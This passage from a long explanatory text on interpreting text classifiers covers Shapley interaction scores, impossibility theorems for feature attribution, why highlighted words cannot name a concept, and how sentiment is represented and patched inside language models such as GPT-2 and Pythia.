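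*LS-Tree* (2019) locates interactions on the grammatical tree of a sentence. A high score at "not" alone suggests that the model treats the word as positive or negative. A high score one level up, at the phrase that contains "not", suggests that the model combines the word with its neighbours. This distinction is probably more useful to a developer than the exact size of either score.

### Highlights of pairs and spans

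A display can show interactions by linking words instead of only colouring them. The shapiq demonstration uses a network diagram to show which words in "I really loved this amazing film" strengthen or weaken each other's effect, though even that six-word sentence has 15 pairs of words.

In a longer text, the interaction of two words can change with the other words that are visible. The Shapley interaction index therefore takes a weighted average over all sets S of the other words:

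φ_ij = Σ_S weight(S) × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

Isolated token pairs can be hard to interpret. In Sun's fact-checking example, a model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. One of the most important token pairs might be "USA" and "California", which means little by itself. Highlighting pairs of spans could instead link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". One way to build such spans is to treat the tokens as a network connected by their interactions and look for tightly connected groups.

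Sun compared highlights of tokens, token pairs and span pairs on several properties. Span pairs did best on most of them, but comprehensiveness traded off against agreement with human annotations. So spans that read like a person's reasons are not always the ones whose removal changes the prediction most.

Some effects need more than two words. In "not that bad", the model's treatment of the phrase may depend on all three. The general formula subtracts the effects of every smaller group:

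I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Adding up I for every group inside a set of visible words, including the empty group, gives back the class score for that set. The complete list of interactions therefore loses nothing. The trouble is its length:

| Tokens in the text | Pairs | Groups of three | Pairs of separate spans | Groups of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 210 | 255 |
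| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 7,315 | 1,048,575 |
| 179 | 15,931 | 939,929 | about 43 million | about 8 × 10^53 |

The last row represents the average IMDb review. Even pairs can take too long to score. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

Researchers have tried two ways around this, one of which is to consider only neighbours. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) repeatedly divides a text into smaller spans, measuring the interaction between the two sides of each possible cut. To save computation, it assumes that words interact mostly with nearby words. This is reasonable for "not bad", but less reasonable when the two words are far apart, as in "I would not, whatever the other critics may tell you, call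 this film bad".

The other is to look for the few interactions that matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's output on every masked version of its input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found a similar concentration in models including Llama, Qwen and RoBERTa on financial text. It also describes conditions under which this should happen, including that the model doesn't rely on effects that need a very large number of tokens at once.

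Such concentration makes a faster search possible. According to *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), if only K interactions matter in a text of n tokens, one algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to nK log n, far fewer than 2^n. The formula for I(S) adds and subtracts many class scores, so small errors can build up. *SPEX* (2025) instead rewrites the scores with a Fourier transform, in which small errors stay small. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes SPEX as the first robust interaction method to handle about 1,000 features. ProxySPEX reduces the number of model runs by fitting a less compute-intensive model to imitate the original.

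These results make interactions practical to compute, but there may be too many to read. If 3% of the possible groups of tokens in a 20-token review mattered, that would be more than 31,000 groups. A display can show only a small selection, and the reader can't see what it leaves out.

Listing more interactions also doesn't make the explanation more general. A score of 3.5 for "not" and "bad" describes those two tokens in one review. The score would fit a model that reverses the sentiment of anything after "not", or one that has memorised "not bad" as a fixed expression. To tell which, a developer would have to test "not dull", "never boring" and "hardly a failure" and decide that they are all examples of the same thing. That generalisation comes from the developer, because each score still applies only to particular words.

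### An impossibility theorem

The problem with Models A and B is an instance of a more general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to know how a model's output changes when one input feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises or that it falls, using only the scores.

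The theorem applies to scoring methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models. Near the input, the model must be able to behave in either of the two ways the user is considering. Further away, it must be able to match simple functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size can do this. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the small region the user is asking about.

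Under these assumptions, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. For example, if a rule is right at least 80% of the time about every model whose output rises, it is right at most 20% of the time about some model whose output falls.

A single feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness requires the score to be f(1) − f(0). The model f(x) = x gets a score of 1, and its output is rising at the input. A second model follows 3x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Its output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so its score is also 1, but its output is falling at the input. Any rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for both models.

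In general, the proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away until the score takes any desired value. The argument extends to inputs with many features because linearity determines a feature's score when the model ignores all the others.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that any particular highlight is misleading. Trained networks might avoid the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of models, ax^n − x with a random a. They proved that under mild conditions the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for more than a quarter of these models.

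They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications and wine measurements, and three image datasets. One task was to decide whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and the other was whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because both tasks concern small changes, but every method was near chance on images.

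None of the experiments used text, and the theorem assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues write that the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few distinct values. Shapley highlights of reviews treat each word as either visible or hidden, which is only two values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them. It fits Integrated Gradients better because token vectors are continuous, although a slightly changed vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. For visible and hidden words, the "not bad" models show the same limitation without the theorem, because the score of "bad" stays at −0.25 while the effect of deleting it can be anything.

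Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then running the model to get the answer. This can take a lot of computation. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time with no false alarms.

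For a short review, following the same advice can take only a few extra runs. One run shows what happens when "bad" is removed, and four runs, one for each row of the first table, fully distinguish Model A from Model B. However, the user must already have a question to test. A highlight can help by suggesting which words to change first, as long as the user then checks the effect.

### Near-synonyms and retrained models

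Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. A stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, which is different from the sense of "complete" in which scores add up to a total.

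The proof takes four lines. Suppose two training runs produce equally good models, and the first relies more on feature j while the second relies more on feature k. A complete ranking must choose an order, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for the second model, but faithfulness to the second model requires k above j. So a ranking can't be complete, stable and faithful at once. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer in Lean, a language for formal mathematics.

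This depends on such a pair of models existing. That is likely when two features are correlated, because features that carry the same information can replace each other without making the model less accurate. But the features must also be about equally important. In data on breast tumours, perimeter and area, which both measure size, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed between 48% of retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order differed only 2% of the time.

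Giving up completeness and allowing ties avoids this problem. Caraker and colleagues average the scores of many retrained models, so interchangeable features score roughly the same. Averaging 25 models reduced reversals to below 1% in simulated data. With 25 models, the order of tumour perimeter and area still changed 30% of the time. It became stable only with 50, which revealed a slight real difference between the two. Training even 25 copies of a large language model would usually be far too expensive.

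If a review calls a film "dull and tedious", a model from one training run might give "dull" −2 and "tedious" −1, while a model from another run does the reverse. Even if both highlights are faithful, a developer can't conclude that "dull" matters more in general or that the order will stay the same after the next update. Averaging gives both words −1.5, which is a fair summary of the two models but doesn't match either one. Someone investigating a deployed model's decision should therefore use that model's own scores, even if they are unstable.

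The main theorem is about a feature's importance across a dataset, not its score in one text. Caraker and colleagues argue that scores for single inputs are at least as unstable on average, if differences between models are roughly independent of differences between inputs. It is also less clear how often words are correlated strongly enough to meet the theorem's condition. Most reviewers who write "dull" don't also write "tedious", even though the words have similar meanings. In an experiment on newsgroup posts, with 50 models that ignored word order, only two pairs of words swapped places in the ranking more than 10% of the time, but the top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of the posts.

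Caraker and colleagues also trained five copies of DistilBERT on SST-2 and ranked neighbouring words by attention. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, and "not" and "bad" had a reversal rate of 40%. With only five models, a 40% rate may mean that one copy disagreed with the other four. Attention weights don't meet the assumptions behind the paper's numerical results, and Caraker and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than an extension of the theorem.

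## Why highlighted words cannot name a concept

Even a complete and stable set of scores describes a review only through the review's own words. Madsen and colleagues see this as the limit of highlights and contrast them with written explanations, which can use abstract concepts.

Their survey sorts explanation methods from the least to the most abstract, with highlights at the bottom. The quoted texts in this table are their invented examples for the review "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy":

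| Kind of explanation | What it covers | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Input features (highlights) | one text | colours over the eight tokens |
| Adversarial examples | one text | "the year 's finest and most unforeseeable comedy", which the model gets wrong |
| Influential examples | one text | a similar training review, such as "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy" |
| Counterfactuals | one text | "the year 's worst and most predictable comedy", which reverses the prediction |
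| Natural language | one text | "unpredictable comedies are funny" |
| Concepts | one class | how much a property such as the film's genre matters for the class |
| Vocabulary | whole model | which words the model treats as similar |
| Ensemble | whole model | a few explained reviews that represent the model |
| Linguistic information | whole model | whether the model's vectors contain grammatical information |
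| Rules | whole model | changing "the year 's" to "this year" reverses 1% of predictions |

Madsen and colleagues call this order approximate and give a counterexample. Printing all of a model's weights explains the whole model, but it is arguably the least abstract explanation possible. A written explanation, by contrast, can name an idea while covering only one review. How much an explanation covers is therefore separate from how abstract it is, and a highlight scores low on both.

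According to the survey, more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less accurately, so a low place in the table is not a fault in itself. The claim that highlights are "limited" combines four different limits, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Only the reviewer's words

The sentences "we never feel anything for these characters" and "the leads left me cold" share no words, but both complain that the characters leave the viewer unmoved. Highlighting can only colour the seven words in the first sentence and the five in the second, and none of those words expresses the complaint by itself. A better scoring method would only give the same words different scores, so it could not name the complaint either.

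Sun describes scores for single tokens as the most common form of highlight, and some of the problem comes from how small these units are. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) points out that many medical concepts are phrases, such as "chronic kidney disease", and that token scores break them up and draw attention to isolated words. Merging the tokens fixes this because the doctor wrote down the name of the disease. Merging "left me cold" also makes the highlight easier to read, but the phrase is still one reviewer's wording of the complaint.

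Some methods described as concept-level have the same limit, because their "concepts" are still words from the input. ConceptX, from *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025), leaves out function words and scores only words with many connections in ConceptNet, a database of how words relate in meaning.

Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) object in *SELFEXPLAIN* that word scores are "limited to the input feature space". Their classifier also retrieves related phrases from its training data. When the input contains "the good soup", it can return "great food" and "excellent taste". These phrases go beyond the input, but the user still has to work out what they have in common.

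Other properties are not contained in any single phrase. In "What a masterpiece, I only checked my watch forty times", the sarcasm comes from the clash between the two halves. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, count sarcasm and formal tone as concepts because people can recognise them in a text. They also treat "What in the input mattered?" and "What topics/ideas are responsible for that?" as questions that need different kinds of explanation, and highlighted words can provide only the first kind.

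### One review at a time

A concept applies to many texts. If a classifier responds to the complaint that the characters stir no emotion, it should also respond to "the leads left me cold" and to wordings nobody has written yet. A reader can't predict those responses from a highlight of "we never feel anything for these characters". Madsen and colleagues say that explanations of single inputs can provide only anecdotal evidence.

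Comparing highlights from several documents helps if they overlap, but they may not. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* (2017) notes that keywords chosen for one document need not match those of other documents in the same class, which makes it hard to get an overview of the class. In the extreme case of the two complaints, a developer might see "never" and "feel" highlighted in one and "cold" in the other, and only someone who understands English would know that the words belong together.

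### What the reviewer left out

A restaurant review that reads "Parking was easy and the menus were clean" is a weak recommendation because it doesn't mention the food. Suppose a classifier has learned this, and its score for "negative" is 1 for any text that does not praise the food and −1 for any text that does. The review scores 1, and so do the blank text and every version of the review with some words hidden. By completeness, the token scores must add up to 1 − 1 = 0, and here every Shapley value is also 0. The highlight is therefore blank, even though the classifier gives the review its highest score for "negative".

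*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes a similar possibility, in which a model predicts one class by default because it finds no evidence for the others. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this in image classifiers. It defines a unit in a network as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation. For example, a network can recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed. Attribution methods miss this evidence because they can colour only what is in the picture.

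They propose computing the score for one class on inputs from other classes. In the restaurant example, this means explaining the "negative" score of a review that says "the food was delicious". That score is −1, which is 2 lower than the blank text's score, so "delicious" gets −2. The developer can then infer that missing praise raises the "negative" score.

This trick is useful, but the evidence is highlighted in a different review, and the user has to connect the two. It also requires signed scores, and Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative score doesn't prove that the model uses the absence of the feature. Their experiments used images, so it is unclear how well the method would work on real reviews.

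### Different reasons, same colours

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use the example "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal". If a highlight colours "Socrates", the model may have responded to the word itself, the fact that it is a name, its place as the subject of a premise, its role in the logical argument, or just the capital letter. Zhang and Wang argue that an explanation is ambiguous unless different concepts correspond to different units, and many concepts share the same token.

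They think this is less of a problem for image highlights. A patch showing a dog's ear might matter for its shape, colour or texture, but these are closely related. But *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues that even for images, attribution shows which parts influence a model but not which features the model detects there, so people have to guess and may guess wrong.

In the film review, "characters" might have a high score because the complaint is about the characters, or because disappointed critics happen to use the word more often. A developer who knows exactly how the words in the sentence interact still cannot tell which explanation is correct.

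Suppose that Model T (for "tracker") gives a low score to any text that says the characters leave the viewer unmoved, however it is worded. Model M (for "memoriser") only has a table of T's scores for the 160 versions of the two complaints that can be made by hiding words. The seven-word complaint has 2⁷ = 128 versions, and the five-word one has 2⁵ = 32. M gives every other text a neutral score.

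Occlusion and Shapley values use only the scores in that table, so both models get identical highlights and interaction scores for both sentences. But T gives a low score to "I couldn't have cared less who survived", and M does not. Gradient methods use the network's internal computations and could give the two models different numbers, but those numbers would not show which model tracks the complaint.

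No real classifier is as crude as M, but many could still fall between the two, for example by treating "left me cold" as a fixed negative phrase without connecting it to other phrases for being unmoved.

The data in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) include a negative film review whose writer recalls having had "high hopes" for the film despite not knowing the book. LIME gave its highest score to "hopes", another method to "good", and Integrated Gradients to the word fragment "ere". Even if LIME is right, the model could have relied on "hopes" for several reasons. It may have learned that reviewers mention their hopes when a film has disappointed them, that "high hopes" is a bad sign, or only that the word is more common in negative reviews. Most readers will probably think of disappointment, but the score is compatible with all three.

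### A rewording test

Telling Model T from Model M requires new texts. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect rewordings of the complaint that share few words with the original or with each other, and ask people to confirm that they make the same complaint.
2. Write contrasting sentences that keep the original words but remove the complaint.
3. Run the classifier on both sets.

A model that matches words and a model that tracks the complaint should then give different results:

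| Sentence | Makes the complaint? | Word-matching model | Complaint-tracking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| we never feel anything for these characters | yes | negative | negative |
| the leads left me cold | yes | negative only if it has learned these words | negative |
| I couldn't have cared less who survived | yes | negative only if it has learned these words | negative |
| we never feel anything but love for these characters | no | negative | positive |

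The last sentence contains all seven original words in the same order. The test needs both kinds of sentence, because a model that labels everything negative would pass the first three rows.

Passing all four rows doesn't show that the model distinguishes this complaint from others. A sentiment classifier outputs only "positive" or "negative", so a model that detects any kind of dissatisfaction would also pass. A stricter test adds each wording to the same review and measures how far the score falls. If a complaint about the sound quality lowers the score by the same amount, that is evidence that the model responds to complaints in general.

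Software can do part of this work. The survey describes SEA, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues that takes rewordings from a paraphrasing model and looks for one that changes the prediction. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the paraphrasing model rewrites the text x as y. SEA measures the similarity of a rewording x̃ to the original as

S(x, x̃) = min(1, q(x̃ | x) / q(x | x))

and accepts only rewordings that score at least 0.8. Dividing by q(x | x) corrects for length, since any particular long sentence is less probable than a short one. In the survey's invented example, "we never empathize for these characters" has a similarity of 0.93, and the probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.11. A real result like this would be strong evidence that the classifier relied on the word "feel" and not on the complaint.

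Failing to find such a rewording would be much weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion. A paraphrasing model probably tends to make small changes, so it may never produce rewordings like "the leads left me cold", which would test the classifier hardest.

### Why "fit" predicts a bad review

A highlighted word can also suggest the wrong concept. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews in five product categories, with 200,000 reviews in each. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted negative sentiment. Buyers expect parts to fit, so they mostly mention fit when a part doesn't.

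The researchers looked for other words whose effect would surprise people. They asked a language model which sentiment each word seemed to express, and compared its answers with the classifiers' weights. They also extracted typical phrases for each word, by adding neighbouring words until the language model was at least 80% sure of the sentiment:

| Word | Surprisingly predicts | Phrases from positive reviews | Phrases from negative reviews |
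|---|---|---|---|
| problems | positive | "no more problems" | "problems with" |
| minutes | positive | "5 minutes to install" | "broke within minutes" |
| star | negative | "5 star" | "one star" |
| money | negative | "worth the money" | "waste of money" |

Whether a word is a good or bad sign can depend on the product. "Minutes" is a good sign in reviews of car products, where it usually describes a quick installation, but a bad sign in reviews of pet supplies, where it describes how soon something broke.

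Qu and colleagues then showed 300 people four such words each. Those who saw only the word guessed its sentiment correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. Other groups also received one or two of the following: a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, 25 positive and 25 negative example reviews, or the typical phrases.

The pie chart helped people choose the right sentiment, but it did not significantly help them describe situations in which the word would express that sentiment. They also didn't find it more understandable or trustworthy than having no help. Example reviews led to better descriptions but did not significantly help people choose the right sentiment. The phrases improved both, and people who got the phrases and the chart together did well on nearly every measure except confidence, which was about the same in every group.

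To understand "fit", a reader needs to know how reviewers use the word and what satisfied buyers leave out. One participant came close to the second point by writing that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works". That is a fact about thousands of reviews, so highlighting words in a single review cannot show it.

Participants in the study had a harder task in one respect than readers of a normal highlight, because they saw the words without the reviews. Someone who sees "fit" coloured in "these mats do not fit my car" can read the rest of the sentence, but that context can also mislead them. The classifiers in the study scored each word separately, so they could not recognise "do not fit" as a phrase, and "fit" would also push "these mats fit perfectly" towards negative. A reader could correctly understand that the mats fit badly and wrongly conclude that the classifier had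 recognised this too.

### When the reader can fill in the concept

Defenders of highlights can reply that sentiment is an easy case because many reviews contain words that nearly name the reason. If a classifier calls a film review negative and the highlighted word is "boring", few people need further explanation. Qu and colleagues selected difficult words for their study, so their results don't show that readers usually do no better than chance. People's expectations about ordinary words are also predictable. Across 600 words of varying difficulty, participants' judgments correlated with the language model's at 0.91.

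That reply works for many reviews, but difficult words are not rare. The researchers drew 40 of them per product category from the 400 words with the strongest weights, so at least a tenth of those words were misleading or ambiguous by the language model's estimate. Even a clear word like "boring" explains only the review that contains it, and highlighting it doesn't show whether the classifier would react the same way to "I checked my watch every ten minutes".

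Readers can often infer the right concept even without such a word. If "never", "feel" and "characters" are highlighted, most people would say that the viewer didn't care about the characters. This summarises the sentence correctly, and it may well describe the model correctly too. But they would say the same about Model T and Model M, because the two have the same highlight. The abstraction comes from the reader's knowledge of English. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) argues that people fill the gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions about what is plausible. The concept they infer is a reasonable hypothesis about the model, which the rewording test can check.

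### Word lists from many reviews

The strongest reply is that word scores from many inputs can be combined. Madsen and colleagues suggest doing this to explain how a model treats its vocabulary. Researchers had already tried versions of this. *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words* cites earlier work that added up relevance scores over a set of test documents to find the important words for each class.

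*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) does this with Anchors, the method that returns a short list of words sufficient for a prediction. For a word w and a class c, let A⁺ be the number of times w appears as part of an anchor in documents of that class, and A⁻ the number of times it appears outside one. Two of the paper's ranking scores are

G_sq(w, c) = √A⁺

G_av(w, c) = A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)

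Suppose "cold" appears 40 times in negative reviews and is part of an anchor 9 times, while "tedious" appears 4 times and is always part of one. The square-root score ranks "cold" first (3 against 2), but the average ranks "tedious" first (1 against 0.225). The square-root score ranks words higher if they matter often, and the average ranks them higher if they nearly always matter when they appear. A third score also penalises words that matter for several classes. A pooled list therefore depends on which score the researcher chooses, as well as on the choices behind the token scores.

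*Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) also deals with differences between training runs. It repeatedly splits the data at random, trains a classifier and averages the Integrated Gradients scores for each word and class. It keeps only words that come up in a large enough share of the runs and drops words found in very few documents.

Another option is SP-LIME, also described in the survey, which picks a few texts that cover the most important words. It sums each word's absolute LIME scores over the dataset, then selects a fixed number of texts that together contain as much of that total as possible. In a user test, 89% of participants chose the better of two classifiers after seeing these texts, compared with 75% after seeing randomly chosen ones.

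Pooling highlights across inputs weakens the restriction to one input. It can also help with omissions, because someone who sees "delicious" near the top of the positive list may notice that a lukewarm review lacks it. But it doesn't explain why a word is on the list. The surprising words in Qu and colleagues' study came from weights that apply to every review, so those weights were already a list for the whole model. People who saw only the words still guessed at chance. A list also leaves out the sentence around each word, so it may be harder to interpret than a single highlight.

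A list also doesn't connect the two complaints about unmoving characters. "Cold" might appear among the negative words, with "feel" much further down. *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) goes further, with a network that groups important keywords automatically during training. On film reviews, it might put "cold", "distant" and "lifeless" together. A person would still have to decide that the group represents emotional distance. The group would also probably miss "we never feel anything for these characters", because each of those words is common in reviews of every kind.

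## Where a language model keeps sentiment

A highlight connects the words of a review to the model's answer but doesn't show what the model computes in between. Model T tracks the complaint about unmoving characters, while Model M has memorised a table. Their highlights are identical, but their internal workings would have to differ. Only T needs an internal quantity that takes a similar value for "we never feel anything for these characters" and "the leads left me cold". Researchers can look for such quantities in real language models, and sentiment is a well-studied example.

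According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), work in 2017 identified a single "sentiment neuron" in an LSTM, but later analysis suggested that the emotional content is spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the numbers in an activation (a token's vector in one layer).

### One direction for good and bad

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, searched for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models that are tiny by today's standards. They filled a template with adjectives and verbs to make texts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model had to continue. They then recorded the activations at the adjectives. The simplest way to get a direction from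 these is to subtract one average from another:

d = (average activation at positive adjectives) − (average activation at negative adjectives)

Tigges and colleagues tried four other methods. One splits the activations into two clusters, one finds the axis along which they vary most, and one trains a simple classifier and uses its weights. The fourth, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for the direction along which swapping values changes the model's answer most. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to a random direction was about 0.02 or less.

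Once d has length 1, the dot product a · d gives the sentiment value of any activation a. Tigges and colleagues computed this value for tokens from ordinary web pages and asked GPT-4 to label the most extreme ones as positive, negative or neutral. The sentiment value matched GPT-4's label for 78% to 89% of them, depending on the method. That is a good result for directions derived from a few dozen adjectives, although people checked GPT-4's labels only briefly.

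The value also responds to context. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. On 27 examples of negation, the sign at the negated word flipped between layers 1 and 10 in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. A highlight gives "doubt" only one score, so it can't show this change across layers. Some individual neurons seem to contribute to the change. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another to "but" after "not bad".

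### Patching and ablation

Finding sentiment in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does, using pairs of texts such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the model on the first text, saves its activations, and inserts some of them while the model processes the second. If the model's answer shifts towards its answer for the first text, the inserted activations contain information that the model uses.

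Patching a whole activation changes everything in it, so Tigges and colleagues also patched only the sentiment value. If a is the activation being changed and a′ is the one from the other text, the result is

a − (a · d) d + (a′ · d) d

Directional ablation removes the sentiment value without replacing it:

a − (a · d) d

Suppose activations have only two components, the sentiment direction d is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation at "great" is (3, 1). Its sentiment value is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. If the value at "terrible" is −2.4, patching changes the activation at "great" to (0, −3) to match. Ablation changes it to (1.44, −1.08), whose sentiment value is 0. Neither operation changes the part of the activation at right angles to d.

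The table shows how often patching the sentiment value reversed the answer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers patched one layer at a time and reported the best layer. The second column uses the film-review template, and the third uses 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank:

| How the researchers found the direction | Template reviews reversed | Treebank phrases reversed |
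|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Classifier weights | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Two clusters | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Axis of greatest variation | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

DAS optimises for changing the answer, so its perfect result on the template is unsurprising. Its result on treebank phrases is more impressive, because it was trained only on template reviews. Still, the other methods reversed fewer than one phrase in five, and Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit or produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

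Patching transferred best to the treebank in the middle layers. If the direction only reflected which words tend to be positive or negative, the first or last layer would probably have worked best. Tigges and colleagues speculate that the model forms abstract concepts in its middle layers.

### Sentiment stored at commas

The sentiment value also appears at positions other than the emotional words. Tigges and colleagues gave a larger Pythia model (2.8 billion parameters) short stories about two people. In one, John hates parties, and avoids them, while Mary loves parties, and joins them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous".

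Several of the model's attention heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". To test whether the comma mattered, the researchers patched in information from a story with the opposite preferences and measured the change in the logit difference, the gap between the logits of the two possible answers. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't compensate by attending to other tokens. Patching only the words before the commas reduced the logit difference by 38%, patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, and patching both reduced it by 75%.

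Punctuation mattered more when the preferences were further back in the text. In a version with full stops after the preferences, patching the full stops had 29% as much effect as patching the phrases before them. When the researchers added 22 tokens of irrelevant text about hats and bicycles after each preference, this rose to 115%, meaning the model was relying more on the full stops than on the words that expressed the preferences.

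The model collects the sentiment of a phrase at a neutral token and reads it from there later, which Tigges and colleagues call summarisation. The token can also be a name or a noun. In the template reviews, GPT-2 collected sentiment at the second "movie".

They then checked whether this also happens in real film reviews. They took treebank sentences that contained at least one comma and that the 2.8-billion-parameter model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%:

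| Intervention | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove random directions at every token | over 99% | under 2% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 82% | 36% |
| Replace each comma's whole activation with the average comma activation | 81% | 38% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 62% | 76% |

The paper's abstract gives only the relative losses, 76% and 36%. Guessing between two classes is right half the time, so the model's accuracy started 50 percentage points above chance. Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of that margin, and removing it at commas lowered it by 18 points, or 36%. The commas therefore account for nearly half of the total effect.

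Replacing the commas' entire activations hurt performance only slightly more than removing just the sentiment direction from them. So for this task, sentiment was probably most of the information the model used from the commas. But accuracy was still 62% with the direction removed everywhere, so the model must have had some other information about the right answer.

It is less clear how common this is in other models. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found that deleting commas, articles and other minor words consistently lowered language models' performance on two benchmarks, even when the deleted words were irrelevant. This is consistent with such tokens storing context, although deletion also makes the text less natural.

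Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found that models differ greatly in how much they rely on punctuation. They trained GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer logic questions, then set selected activations to zero. Full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. The task didn't involve sentiment, so the results don't contradict the comma finding, but they are a reason not to assume that every model summarises at punctuation.

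### Which token gets the credit

Tigges and colleagues did not compare highlighting methods, so the following is an inference from their results. Two different highlights of "John hates parties, and avoids them" could each be offered to explain why the model predicted "nervous".

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP change the input. The model computes the activation at the comma from the words before it, so hiding "hates" changes that activation too, and the score for "hates" includes the effect that passes through the comma. Hiding the comma leaves "hates" in place, and the model can still use it directly or summarise it at another token. These methods will probably highlight "hates" and "avoids" and give the comma a low score.

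If the later tokens attend mainly to the comma, an attention highlight will give the comma the strongest colour, even though it expresses no feeling. A reader would probably conclude that the method had failed or that the model had learned a strange rule about punctuation.

Removal methods can correctly identify the words that caused the prediction, and attention can correctly show where the model later read the information. But neither shows that the comma's activation contained a negative sentiment value. A highlighted comma isn't proof either, because some tokens attract a lot of attention without storing anything about the sentence. To find out, a developer has to measure the value at the comma and test what happens when it changes.

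### More than a single direction

Even a perfect reading of the sentiment value would explain little about a review. "The leads left me cold" and "the sound was terrible" might have the same value despite being different complaints. In a sentiment classifier, the value is also nearly the same thing as the output it is supposed to explain. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction could be split into more specific ones.

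*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The researchers had a language model describe 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. The model wrote each version in four tones and for four audiences, which gave 3,536 texts. For each pair of good and bad texts, the researchers subtracted one text's activation from the other's.

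On average, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the tone or audience, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But removing this shared direction from the difference for a single pair typically left 83% to 91% of its length. The researchers could use the remainder to predict the tone and audience of texts about new events better than chance, so some of it followed a pattern. They could also change the tone of Llama's writing by adding the remainder's tone components to the model's activations, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment.

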